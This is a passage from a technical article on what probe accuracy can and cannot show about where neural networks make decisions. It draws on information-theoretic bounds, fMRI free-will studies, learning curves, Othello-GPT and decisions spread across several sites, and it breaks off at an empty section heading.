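The ceiling on the decoder's accuracy may be much lower before the reasoning. The model has not yet sampled the text that will lead to its move, and different texts could lead to different moves from the same starting activations. When Arghal and colleagues ran the model ten times on each grid, its moves varied more on larger grids and on those with denser walls. The decoder did better after the reasoning than before it, and part of that improvement may reflect a higher ceiling.

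To estimate a ceiling of this kind, researchers can run the model repeatedly from the same state, but the share of runs that produce the most common move tends to be higher than the true ceiling. If two moves are equally likely, for example, the more common one will make up 62% of ten runs on average, although the true ceiling is 50%. Researchers can avoid this error by finding the most common move in some of the runs and counting how often it occurs in the others. That estimate tends to be slightly too low, because the most common move in the first set of runs is sometimes not the most likely one.

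### From accuracy to information

Accuracy also sets a minimum for how much information the activations carry about the move. Information is measured in bits, and finding out which of four equally common moves the network chose provides 2 bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain if a predictor is wrong in a share e of cases:

H(Y | h) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

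Here Y is the move, h is the vector of activations, and H(Y | h) is the average uncertainty about the move given the activations. H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is wrong. The last term is the uncertainty about which of the other K − 1 moves is right when the prediction is wrong.

At 66.5% accuracy, the error rate e is 0.335 and the two terms are 0.92 and 0.53 bits, for a total of 1.45. Subtracting this from the 2 bits needed to identify the move shows that the activations must carry at least about 0.55 bits. The similarity between 0.55 and the 55% of readable cases is a coincidence.

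If every case is weakly readable as described above, the activations carry exactly this minimum. If 55% of cases are fully readable and the rest are blank, they carry 1.11 bits. If 33% are fully readable and the rest leave two possible moves, they carry 1.33 bits. At the same accuracy, the amount of information can therefore differ by more than a factor of two, even when no other decoder could be more accurate than the probe.

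The minimum is lower when some moves are more common than others, because there is less uncertainty about the move to begin with. If one move makes up 40% of cases and the others 20% each, the total uncertainty is 1.92 bits and the minimum falls to 0.47. The minimum is also subject to sampling error. On 300 test cases, a score of 66.5% has a standard error of 2.7 points, and a true accuracy two standard errors lower would guarantee only about 0.42 bits with equally common moves.

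A different probe might extract more information from the same activations, so a probe's score doesn't set an upper limit on how much they contain. When Arghal and colleagues probed for the contents of each grid cell, an MLP probe reached 75.7% accuracy on 11×11 grids, while a linear probe reached only 39.1%. They take the gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly.

Some of the gap may arise because each probe received the activations together with the coordinates of one cell. A linear probe can only add the contribution of the coordinates to that of the activations, so on any one grid, the cells it assigns to a category must form a single convex patch. Walls are usually scattered, so the probe would make many mistakes even if the activations encoded every wall linearly.

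### Predicting a button press from the brain

A long dispute in neuroscience shows how much people can read into a partial score. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported that the researchers could predict, several seconds before people were aware of choosing, which of two buttons they would press. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger. Afterwards, they reported which letter was on the screen when they decided. In 88.6% of cases, they placed the decision within the second before the press.

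Soon and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a choice from patterns of activity in small regions of the brain. The frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area of the parietal cortex both predicted the choice early. The signal in the frontopolar cortex was present 7 seconds before the conscious decision. Because the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind the activity of neurons, the researchers estimated the true lead at up to 10 seconds. They suggested that the frontopolar cortex might be where the decision was first made, and that the parietal area stored it until it reached awareness.

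The accuracy was about 60%, and chance was 50%. By the first formula above, the choice would be perfectly readable in 20% of cases. Fano's inequality guarantees only about 0.03 of the 1 bit needed to identify the button. The scanner's measurements are also indirect and noisy, so the low accuracy doesn't show that the brain itself held so little information about the choice.

Even the 20% may not apply to individual presses. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011), a replication, reported 57% accuracy. Participants made about 11 presses in each five-minute run, and the classifier received one pattern for all the left presses in a run and another for all the right ones. Each prediction therefore covered five or six presses. Combining presses reduces noise, so a single press would probably be harder to predict.

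The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* puts forward one interpretation, that an unconscious process in the brain has already "decided" while the person still believes the choice is open. The main objection is that the signal may be a bias, which makes the person somewhat more likely to press one button but doesn't determine the choice. An accuracy of 60% fits a bias at least as well as it fits a decision already made.

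A simple model shows how little has to be settled for a prediction to reach 60%. Suppose that a person adds up many small random influences and presses the right button if the total is positive. After a share t of the influences have arrived, the sign of the total so far matches the sign of the final total with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√t)/π

This reaches 60% when t is just under 0.1. At that point, more than 90% of the influences are still to come and can easily reverse the result. In this model, the early signal is a true decision variable but not yet a decision.

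Bode and colleagues discuss a similar possibility. They found that the activity patterns became more stable and more informative as the decision approached, and compared this to a gradual drift towards a threshold. They thought random activity was unlikely to bias a choice so far in advance, but conceded that an unnoticed urge to respond in a regular way might contribute to the early signal. They also said their study could not show that the frontopolar activity caused the choice. Medical Xpress (2008) quotes John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on both studies, as saying of the first that it was not yet known where the final decision was made, or whether a person could still reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared.

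One possible source of bias is the person's own habits. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, repeated the task with 20 students and no scanner. They trained a linear classifier to predict each press from the one before it. For the 12 students whose presses were balanced enough to meet the original study's criterion, the classifier was right 61.6% of the time, about as often as the one that used brain activity. Across all 19 students with usable data, it was right 55.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Lages and Jaworska argued that the brain signal might be a trace of the previous press, though they said their results were not enough to dismiss the original finding.

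Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accepted that the presses were not fully independent. In their own data, the previous press predicted the next one about 62% to 64% of the time. But they pointed out that a trace of the previous press would have to be extremely clear to explain the brain signal. If the previous press predicts the next with 63% accuracy, and a classifier identifies the previous press with accuracy q, it can predict the next with accuracy

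0.63q + 0.37(1 − q)

To reach 60%, q has to be about 88%. The study therefore tested how well the same early activity predicted the previous press. It did not predict that press significantly, and it predicted the coming press significantly better. This is good evidence against a simple trace of the last press, but it does not rule out other biases. The early activity could carry new information about the next press without determining it.

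### Easy to read but a small part of the activity

A high score would not show how prominent the decision is at a site either. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use an "encoding probe" that predicts the activations from a set of known properties, the reverse of a standard probe. They fit a linear regression with all the properties, then remove one and fit it again. The increase in the unexplained share of the variance measures what that property contributed beyond the others.

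They applied this to wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model, and to versions of it fine-tuned for different tasks. The properties included the sound of the voice, the speaker's identity and the phones (individual speech sounds). In the top layers of a version trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still tell phones apart better than a baseline that always guessed the most common phone. But removing the phones from the encoding probe for those layers made hardly any difference, while removing the speaker's identity left almost all of the variance unexplained. In a version trained to recognise speech, the speaker's identity was readable in the top layers but contributed very little.

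A property that probes decode more accurately can contribute less to the activations. In the original wav2vec2, ordinary probes had a balanced accuracy of up to 94.5% for the speaker and up to 70.3% for phones, yet phones contributed more to the activations.

A probe can be accurate even when the choice it detects accounts for little of the variance, because a classifier needs only one reliable difference. Suppose that a vector has 512 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that a yes-or-no choice adds 3 to one of them for "yes" and subtracts 3 for "no". A probe that reads that number will be right 99.9% of the time, although the choice accounts for only 9/521, or 1.7%, of the total variance.

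For the same reason, a small contribution doesn't mean that the network doesn't use a property, since its output layer might depend on that one number. Shen and colleagues stress that their method can't show what the model uses. The measured contribution also depends on how many numbers describe the property. When they reduced their description of word meaning from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. A choice among four moves can be described with three numbers, so it would probably account for little of the variance even at a site that determines the move.

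### What a partial score leaves open

A score of 66.5% is an average over many cases and doesn't imply that the network has partly made each decision. The network may have fully decided some cases and not started on others. It may have decided all of them, but in a form that the probe reads badly. Or it may have decided none, if the probe is only picking up a bias or a feature of the input that usually goes with the chosen move.

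Researchers also cannot conclude that this site stores 55% of the decision, or 0.55 bits of it. The 55% figure assumes that the probe can read the decision fully in some cases and not at all in the others, and the 0.55 bits is only a minimum. Both figures would change with a better probe, even though the activations would stay the same.

A partly successful probe is even weaker evidence that the rest of the decision is stored somewhere else. The missing part may be encoded nonlinearly at the same site, the network may not have computed it yet, or it may depend on a random draw that no activation contains. Even if a probe on a second site also scored 66.5%, the two sites might hold the same information, in which case probing them together would add nothing.

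## When a probe scores low, how can an undertrained readout be recognised?

A readout is any map from activations to a prediction, such as a probe or the network's own output layer. An undertrained readout scores lower than the activations at its site allow, because it had too few training examples, its optimiser failed or the researchers chose its settings badly. A probe can also score low because its labels don't match the distinction the network makes, or because the network encodes the decision in a form that no linear map can read. In all these cases, the decision may be fully present at the site.

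### Comparing training and test scores

A probe's score on its training examples is a poor guide to how well it works, but it can help explain why the probe fails. Every row of the table except the last describes a case where the decision is present at the site.

| Cause of the low test score | Training score | Test score | What raises the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | High, often 100% | Much lower | More examples |
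| Failed optimisation | Low | Low | Longer training or a different optimiser |
| Too much regularisation | Low | About the same as in training | A weaker penalty |
| Badly posed label | Low, given enough examples | About the same as in training | A different label |
| Non-linear code | Low, given enough examples | About the same as in training | A non-linear probe |
| Nothing to read | Chance, given enough examples | Chance | Nothing |

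Optimisation fails when training stops far from the best fit. Because a linear probe's loss is convex, two runs from different starting points should end with nearly the same loss. If they don't, at least one stopped too early.

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, often λ|W|², to the loss. As λ grows, W shrinks towards zero and the probe gives every example nearly the same probabilities. The penalty usually excludes the offsets b, so if one move is more common than the others, a heavily penalised probe will always predict that move.

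The last three rows are hard to distinguish using only a linear probe's scores. With too few examples, they also show the first row's pattern, so researchers should start by checking the amount of data. If none of the faults applies, part of the decision may be made elsewhere, which researchers can test by extending the probe to more sites.

### When random labels fit perfectly

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear classifier can fit labels that have nothing to do with the data. Take n vectors of d numbers each and toss a coin to give each vector one of two labels. The vectors must be in general position, which means that any d of them are linearly independent. The probability that some weighted sum is positive for all the vectors with one label and negative for all the others is

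P = 2^(1−n) × Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (n−1 choose k)

This is also the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, and it is exactly one half when n = 2d. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that the probability approaches a step function as d grows, so when d is large, a perfect fit is almost certain with fewer than 2d examples and almost impossible with more.

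For example, each vector in GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers, and Arghal and colleagues trained their decoders on 3,000 of its routes through grids. If a linear probe were trained on one vector from each route, with coin tosses as labels, the chance that it could not fit them perfectly would equal the chance of getting at least 2,880 heads in 2,999 tosses. The expected number of heads is about 1,500, with a standard deviation of 27, so a perfect fit is practically certain. The probability of a perfect fit would still be about 98% with 5,600 examples, but only 2% with 5,920. Random labels for four moves would also fit with 3,000 examples, because the probe could separate each move from the other three.

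A training accuracy of 100% would therefore be no evidence that these vectors encode the move. The smallest Sokoban probes don't have this problem, because with only 32 inputs they could fit random labels for only up to about 64 examples, and Bush and colleagues used nearly seven million.

Having slightly more than twice as many examples as dimensions isn't always enough to make a perfect fit unlikely. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extends the result, for normally distributed data, to uneven labels and to labels that depend on the data. If 90% of the labels are the same, a perfect fit remains likely up to about 3.9 examples per dimension, or roughly 11,300 examples for a vector of 2,880 numbers. The limit is higher if the activations predict the labels.

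Logistic regression also has no best solution when the probe fits the training labels perfectly, because scaling up all its weights always lowers the loss. The final weights, and so the test score, depend on when training stopped or how strong the penalty was.

However, activations may not fill all the available dimensions. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) showed that for data made of low-dimensional pieces, the limit is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If all the vectors in the example lay in the same 500-dimensional subspace, random labels would usually stop fitting at about 1,000 examples. Shuffling the training labels and retraining the probe shows whether it can fit random labels. If it still fits perfectly, its training accuracy on the real labels is uninformative.

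### Probes that did not learn

A probe whose optimisation has failed may do no better than guessing even on its training examples. This spoiled Han and colleagues' attempt to cross two models with two tasks. They used attention probes, whose loss can have poor local minima.

For Qwen3-8B on the DecisionDepth puzzles, the loss in one of the three training runs for the next mention rose from 1.739 to 1.831 at layer 22 and from 1.771 to 1.905 at layer 31. All the main probes for the next mention ended with losses between 1.80 and 1.91, while uniform guessing gave about 1.79 on similar puzzles. The probes for the final answer reached 1.00 to 1.64. Han and colleagues had decided in advance to discard a layer's results if the training loss of any main probe did not fall, so they never calculated the accuracies.

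With Qwen3.5-4B, training loss fell for only 2 of the 12 probes trained to predict the next mention. An earlier, simpler probe had predicted that model's next mention with 96.6% accuracy on the same kind of puzzle, although only at selected tokens and with the model's reasoning mode switched off. The later probes' failure is therefore poor evidence that the signal was missing.

A single failed run can also distort an average. At layer 27 of Qwen3.5-4B, on MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention in two of three runs, by 31.8 and 35.2 percentage points. In the third, the probe for the final answer did not improve on the held-out examples used to monitor training, and the next mention appeared easier to read by 34.5 points. The final answer's average lead over the three runs was therefore only 10.8 points. Reporting each run separately, with its loss before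 and after training, makes such failures visible.

### Testing whether more examples would help

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) distinguishes training curves from learning curves, which people often confuse. A training curve plots the loss as the optimiser runs, so it can reveal that a probe's training stopped too early. To check whether the probe had too few training examples, one can use a learning curve, which plots the expected error on new data against the number of examples.

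An idealised case shows how much the number of examples can matter. Suppose that a network's yes-or-no choice is exactly the sign of one weighted sum of its d activations, and that the activations vary independently and by equal amounts. A perfect linear probe exists. But a probe trained on n examples that uses the difference between the average "yes" and the average "no", like that of Cox and colleagues, has an expected accuracy of about

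1 − arccos(√(2n/(2n + πd)))/π

With 2,880 activations, this gives the following learning curve.

| Training examples | Expected test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 300 | 58% |
| 3,000 | 72% |
| 30,000 | 88% |
| 300,000 | 96% |

The score keeps rising beyond 3,000 examples, which shows that the probe is undertrained. Someone who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the network had only partly made its choice. A choice is often much easier to find in real activations than in this calculation, and Cox and colleagues got near-perfect scores on some tasks from 500 examples. The calculation shows only that too little data can hide most of a perfectly linear signal.

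To estimate a learning curve, researchers can train the probe on random subsets of different sizes, test it on the remaining examples and average the results over several repetitions. Viering and Loog suggest spacing the sizes on a logarithmic scale, because a linear one can hide small but real gains. They also recommend retuning settings such as the regularisation penalty at each size, since the best values can depend strongly on the number of examples. If researchers keep a penalty that suited 300 examples, it may flatten the curve at 30,000 even though the probe could still improve with a different penalty.

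Adding training data can temporarily make a probe worse. When a linear classifier is fitted by least squares without regularisation, its error typically peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, as with 3,000 examples and 2,880 dimensions.

The curves for two sites can also cross, so the site that looks better with few examples may be worse with many. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, present a method that uses a small pilot study to estimate how many more examples researchers need to tell two probing set-ups apart.

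### Description length and its surplus

A learning curve can also be summarised as a cost. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels one at a time, and before each one, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log p to send. The total is the description length:

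MDL = −Σ_{i=1}^{n} log p_i(y_i | h_i)

Here p_i is the prediction of the probe trained on the examples before example i, and MDL stands for minimum description length. The expected total is the area under the learning curve, plotted as loss, so a site from which a probe learns quickly has a short description length.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, objected that both the description length and the test loss depend on how many examples happen to be available. They proposed choosing a target loss ε first and measuring what it costs to reach it. If L(i) is the expected loss on new data after training on i examples, their two measures are

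surplus description length = Σ_{i=1}^{∞} max(0, L(i) − ε)

ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

In an invented example, the loss of a four-move probe is 1.39 for the first 1,000 examples, which is no better than guessing, and then drops to 0.3. The description length is 2,590 for 5,000 examples and 4,090 for 10,000, even though the site is the same. With a target loss of 0.4, the surplus description length is 990 in both cases, and the sample complexity is about 1,000.

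Whitney and colleagues tested these measures on ELMo, using the same part-of-speech task as Hewitt and Liang. Layer 0 is the lowest layer.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 461 examples | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Description length with 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Loss with 474,838 examples | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Description length with 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
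| Surplus description length for a loss of 0.1 | over 40,882 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

With 461 examples, layer 0 has the shortest description length, but with the full set it has by far the longest. The two new measures avoid ranking the layers too early because, with 461 examples, they give only lower bounds for all three. For layer 0, even the full set gives only a lower bound of "more than 474,838 examples", which is a more accurate result for an unfinished probe than a score that looks final.

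These measures still depend on the type of probe and its settings, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge, and a faulty optimiser may never reach the target. They also need a sensible target, because no amount of data will be enough if ε is lower than the activations allow. Whitney and colleagues suggest using the loss that a large model achieves on the raw input, though there is often a better reference point when the probe predicts the network's own decision.

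### Calibrating the probe at the output layer

Many networks have a site where researchers know in advance how well a linear probe can do. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) write a language model's score for token v as h · w_v, where h is the final vector after normalisation and w_v is the token's row of weights in the output layer. The greedy choice is the option with the highest score, so the rows for the available options already form a linear probe that predicts it with 100% accuracy.

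Researchers can ignore those rows and train a new probe at this site, using the same number of examples and the same settings as for their other probes. If the labels are the network's greedy choices, 100% accuracy is possible at this site, so any shortfall beyond sampling error is due to the probe.

Suppose a probe scores 66% at layer 2 of the grid network. If the same method scores only 70% at the final layer, the 66% may reflect the method more than layer 2. If it scores 99% at the final layer, the method works at that layer, and the low score at layer 2 needs another explanation. A learning curve for layer 2 is still useful, because the choice may account for less of the variation in the activations there and so be harder to find.

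The calibration is exact only if the probe receives the same vector as the output layer. Before that layer, many models divide the vector by its root mean square and multiply each number by a fixed weight. This doesn't change which option wins, because the division affects all the scores equally, so the greedy choice is also a linear readout of the vector before normalisation. Other models use layer normalisation, which can also add a fixed vector after the division. The score for option k is then

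s_k = a_k · h/σ + c_k

where a_k and c_k are fixed and σ, the standard deviation of the numbers in h, changes with the input. When σ is large, the offsets c_k matter more. A linear probe on the vector before normalisation may therefore be unable to match every choice, and researchers should train it on the normalised vector instead.

The calibration also fails if the output stage is not linear. In the modular-division network of Saurez and colleagues, an MLP output layer could use activations that a linear probe could not. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) found a much smaller mismatch in models that generate a vector for each token and then turn all the vectors into text together. One of them, ELF, uses its whole network for this last step and takes context into account. Linear maps with an offset, trained to copy the result one token at a time,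 matched 97.17% of ELF's token choices and 95.74% of those of a second model, AURORA.

Better training could not remove all of the remaining error. When Du and Ma kept eight vectors in a sequence fixed and disturbed the others, ELF's output stage changed 1% to 2.4% of its choices for the fixed vectors, depending on the version of the model. A readout that receives only one vector cannot reproduce these changes. The disturbances were artificial, but they show that undertraining can't explain all of a probe's shortfall when the output stage uses context.

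A probe's success at the final layer is still weak evidence of where the network made its decision, because the final-layer vector determines the greedy choice wherever the decision was made.

### When the network's own readout lags behind

A network's output layer can itself be too undertrained to read out the correct answer. He and colleagues studied this in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. One of their prompts was "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are", not "is". After 1,000 training steps, the 1-billion-parameter model preferred "is". When the researchers applied the output layer from the end of training to that model's final vector, the preference switched to "are".

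He and colleagues call this exchange a readout swap, which holds the activations fixed and changes only the weights that turn them into scores. On a set of similar prompts, the swap raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. The two output layers may use differently oriented coordinates, so they also rotated the later layer to match the earlier one as closely as possible. Accuracy then fell to 56.6%, compared with 50% for chance. The gain depended on the later layer's orientation, so it is weak evidence that the later layer was simply better at extracting what the activations contained.

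The evidence from probes is stronger. By step 512, a linear probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model identified whether the subject was singular or plural with almost perfect accuracy. The model's own output layer and the best output layer from any other intermediate stage of training were both still at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers stayed near chance, so neither obvious clues in the text nor overfitting explains the result.

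Swaps also helped with ordinary text. Applying the output layer from step 1,000 to the 1-billion-parameter model's vectors from step 256 lowered the next-token loss by 1.50, which raised the geometric mean probability of the correct token by a factor of about 4.5. For vectors from step 512, the loss fell by only 0.15. An output layer from a different stage was still the best choice even after rotation.

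To test whether slow learning in the output layer caused the lag, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters and changed only that layer's learning rate. At the normal rate and at four times that rate, the gap between a probe and the model's own output had closed by step 1,024. At a quarter of the normal rate, it took until step 2,048. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. They ran each setting only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

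The calibration for the model's own choice still holds. At step 512, the output layer determines whether the model outputs "is" or "are", even if it is right only half the time. So a probe can beat the output layer at finding the correct verb, but not at predicting the greedy choice.

### Planting a signal

At most sites, researchers don't know what a perfect probe would score, but they can add a known signal to the activations and check whether the probe detects it. Han and colleagues did this at the point just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, where their probes could hardly predict the final answer. They added the vector that represents the right candidate, at full strength or a fraction of it, and retrained the probe.

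| Model, on DecisionDepth | Full strength | 0.1 | 0.03 | Nothing added | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.5% | 31.7% | 24.9% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 28.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probe could clearly learn from these activations, so a complete failure of training does not explain its low score without a planted signal. However, it was less sensitive to weak signals. By the same threshold as before, three standard errors above chance, it only just detected the weakest signal in Qwen3.5-4B and missed it in Llama. On the puzzles about the order of objects, it recovered the full signal 87.9% of the time, but at one tenth of full strength it scored 17.7%, against 17.3% for chance. Failure to find the answer in these puzzles would therefore rule out only a strong signal.

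Researchers also choose the form of a planted signal. The model may represent its answer in a different direction, or in a way that changes from puzzle to puzzle, and the test does not measure how sensitive the probe is to those forms.

In another experiment, Han and colleagues used planting to decide whether a result was worth interpreting. They looked for the final answer to MMLU questions at the end of the prompt. In their first attempt, the probe did not detect the planted signal well enough, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative. They then represented the four options by fixed codes instead of by their text. The new probe recovered the planted option 100% of the time with the signal at full strength and 88.2% of the time at one tenth of that strength. They examined the real activations only after this check, and the probe scored 26.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. This result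 is better evidence than the first attempt would have given, though it applies only to one layer and one type of probe.

A probe can also score low because it is too simple, which can be tested by making it larger. Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size on DecisionDepth activations from before the reasoning, without regularisation or early stopping. The largest was an MLP with 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30.0% for the smallest probe to 95.9% for the largest, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, around the chance level of 17.6%. The larger probes had memorised the training puzzles. The smaller probes' low scores were therefore not simply due to their size, but a shortage of training examples would produce the same pattern. A learning curve for the larger probes would help to show whether they had too few examples.

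### Othello and the wrong labels

The best-known case of a misleading low score comes from probing for the state of a board, not for a decision. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs and flip the discs they trap. The network was given only the moves, never the board, but after training on 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

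To find out whether the network kept track of the board, researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained copy of the network. An MLP probe reduced the error to 1.7%, but never below 25.4% on the untrained copy. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

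The linear probes' error rates are consistent with reading occupancy well and colour hardly at all. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, so 47% of squares held a disc. A probe that identified every occupied square but picked colours at random would be wrong on half of those, or about 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes did only slightly better than that.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) provided the explanation. The network represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes could read the board when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty".

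Suppose the activations contain a number z, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number t, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when z × t = +1. No weighted sum of z and t gives this product, so a linear probe for colour fails even though z is readable. An MLP can calculate the product, which made the encoding look non-linear.

A linear probe could miss a decision if its labels describe directions differently from the way the network represents them. Suppose an agent faces north or south equally often and represents its next step as "to my left" or "to my right". East is on its right when it faces north and on its left when it faces south. If it turns left and right equally often in each position, a linear probe for "east" or "west" would score at chance, and more training data would not help.

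When a non-linear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, researchers can split the examples by a variable that might change the label's meaning, such as whose turn it is or which way the agent faces, and train a separate linear probe on each group. In the idealised Othello case, each probe would succeed, because "black" always means "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is. Researchers should confirm a successful split on fresh examples, as they should when they search many sites.

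## How can a decision spread over several places be recognised?

If a probe's score stays low even with more data, better optimisation and a better-chosen label, the decision probably isn't linearly readable at that site. The network may hold it at another site or spread it over several. Researchers can test for a spread-out decision by training one probe on several sites at once, but this wider probe needs more training examples, so it can also be undertrained. It may also succeed by combining information from those sites into a decision that the network has not yet made.

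### What "not localised" can mean

Suppose a network answers "yes" or "no", and researchers have enough data to train linear probes well on any set of sites. If the decision isn't localised at the site they expected, it could be arranged in several ways.

| Arrangement | Probe on one site | Linear probe on all the sites |
|---|---|---|
| Copied to many sites | High at each of them | No better than one copy |
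| Held at another site | Low at the expected site, high at the other | No better than the other site |
| Spread thinly | Slightly above chance at each site | Much better than any one site |
| Coded jointly | At or near chance at every site | High for some codes, chance for others |
| Assembled only at the output | Partly successful where the ingredients are | High if a weighted sum of the ingredients gives the answer |

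The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied is an example of copying, since they could predict its next action from squares across the board.

The standard example of joint coding is exclusive-or. One site holds a random bit, another site holds a second random bit, and the network outputs "yes" if the bits differ. Either bit alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, so both single-site probes perform at chance. A linear probe on both sites also fails, as it did for disc colour in Othello, because the output is uncorrelated with each bit. An MLP probe on both sites can predict the output.

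Other joint codes are linear. Suppose one site contains the choice, written as +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and a second site contains only the same noise values. Probes score 54% on the first site and 50% on the second. A linear probe on both sites can subtract the noise and score 100%.

A decision that the network makes only at the output is harder to recognise. Suppose that one token holds the value of going left, another holds the value of going right, and the output layer picks the larger. If the two values are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and spread, a linear probe on either token predicts the choice 75% of the time. A linear probe on both tokens scores 100%, because the probe itself compares the values. These scores look like those of a decision split between two places, even though no part of the network held the choice before the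 output.

Larger probes make this problem worse. A powerful enough probe on a whole layer can always predict a deterministic network's choice, so its success is not evidence of where the decision is made unless simpler probes or an equally wide baseline probe on the input do worse.

### Sixteen weak sites

The thin-spread case is easiest to understand with numbers. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that each of 16 sites provides one number. Its average differs between "yes" and "no", and the noise around each average is Gaussian. The separation d′ is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The best possible probe on one site has an accuracy of

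Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If d′ is 0.5 at every site, each site alone gives Φ(0.25), or 60%.

Adding up m sites multiplies the difference between the averages by m. If the noise is independent across sites, its standard deviation grows only by a factor of √m, so the separation, d′, also grows by a factor of √m. With 16 sites, d′ is 2 and the accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%.

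| Sites read together | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation d′ | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 64% | 69% | 76% | 84% |

No site stands out, and removing any one of them lowers the full probe's accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. Someone who tested the sites one at a time could easily conclude that all 16 contain almost no information about the decision.

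The gain depends on the noise being independent. If the noise at every pair of sites has a correlation of ρ, the combined separation is

d′ × √(m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ))

If the noise at different sites has a correlation of 0.2, combining 16 sites gives an accuracy of 69%, instead of the 84% they would give with independent noise, and adding more sites could not raise it above about 71%. With a correlation of 1, the sites are copies of one another, so 16 are no better than one. Tokens in the same text draw on much of the same input, so their noise is unlikely to be independent.

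### Why a wider probe needs more data

An undertrained probe can also score 60% at a site where the choice is perfectly readable. In the idealised learning curve for a vector of 2,880 numbers, a probe trained on about 480 examples scores 60%.

To compare this with the thin-spread case, suppose that each of the 16 weak sites now has 2,880 numbers with independent noise, and that the separation of 0.5 lies along one direction at each site. For a probe that uses the difference between the average "yes" and the average "no", the accuracy is about

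Φ((d′/2)/√(1 + 4N/(n × d′²)))

where N is the number of activations the probe reads, n is the number of training examples, and d′ is the separation available from all of those activations together.

| Training examples | One site, choice fully readable | One of 16 weak sites | All 16 weak sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 58% | 51% | 53% |
| 3,000 | 72% | 52% | 60% |
| 30,000 | 88% | 56% | 73% |
| 300,000 | 96% | 59% | 82% |
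| No limit | 100% | 60% | 84% |

With 3,000 examples, even the probe on all 16 weak sites reaches only 60% accuracy, well below its maximum of 84%, because it has to fit 46,080 weights. If the researchers stopped there, they would probably conclude that the sites held very little information about the decision.

Widening the probe can even lower its score. Suppose one of 16 sites has a separation of 2 and the other 15 are empty. With 3,000 examples, a probe on the good site alone scores 76%, and a probe on all 16 scores 60%. The wider probe still has the good site's activations, but it also fits noise at the empty sites. A drop like this is therefore not evidence that the added sites carry no information about the decision.

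Averaging the sites avoids the extra weights, because the probe still reads only 2,880 numbers. If the 16 weak sites represent the choice in the same direction, a probe on their average scores 76% with 3,000 examples instead of 60%. But if only one site has the signal, averaging reduces the separation from 2 to 0.5, and the probe would score only 60% even with unlimited data.

In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) asked language models to find one item in a long list, or an answer in one of 13 documents. They trained linear probes to predict where the item or document was, using either the average activation over tokens or the activation at the last token of the prompt. In the GPT-Neo and Pythia models, probes on the last token did as well as probes on the average, or better. Either the model had already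 gathered the information at the last token or averaging diluted it. The comparison doesn't rule out that a probe reading several tokens separately would do better.

### Separating a spread decision from an undertrained probe

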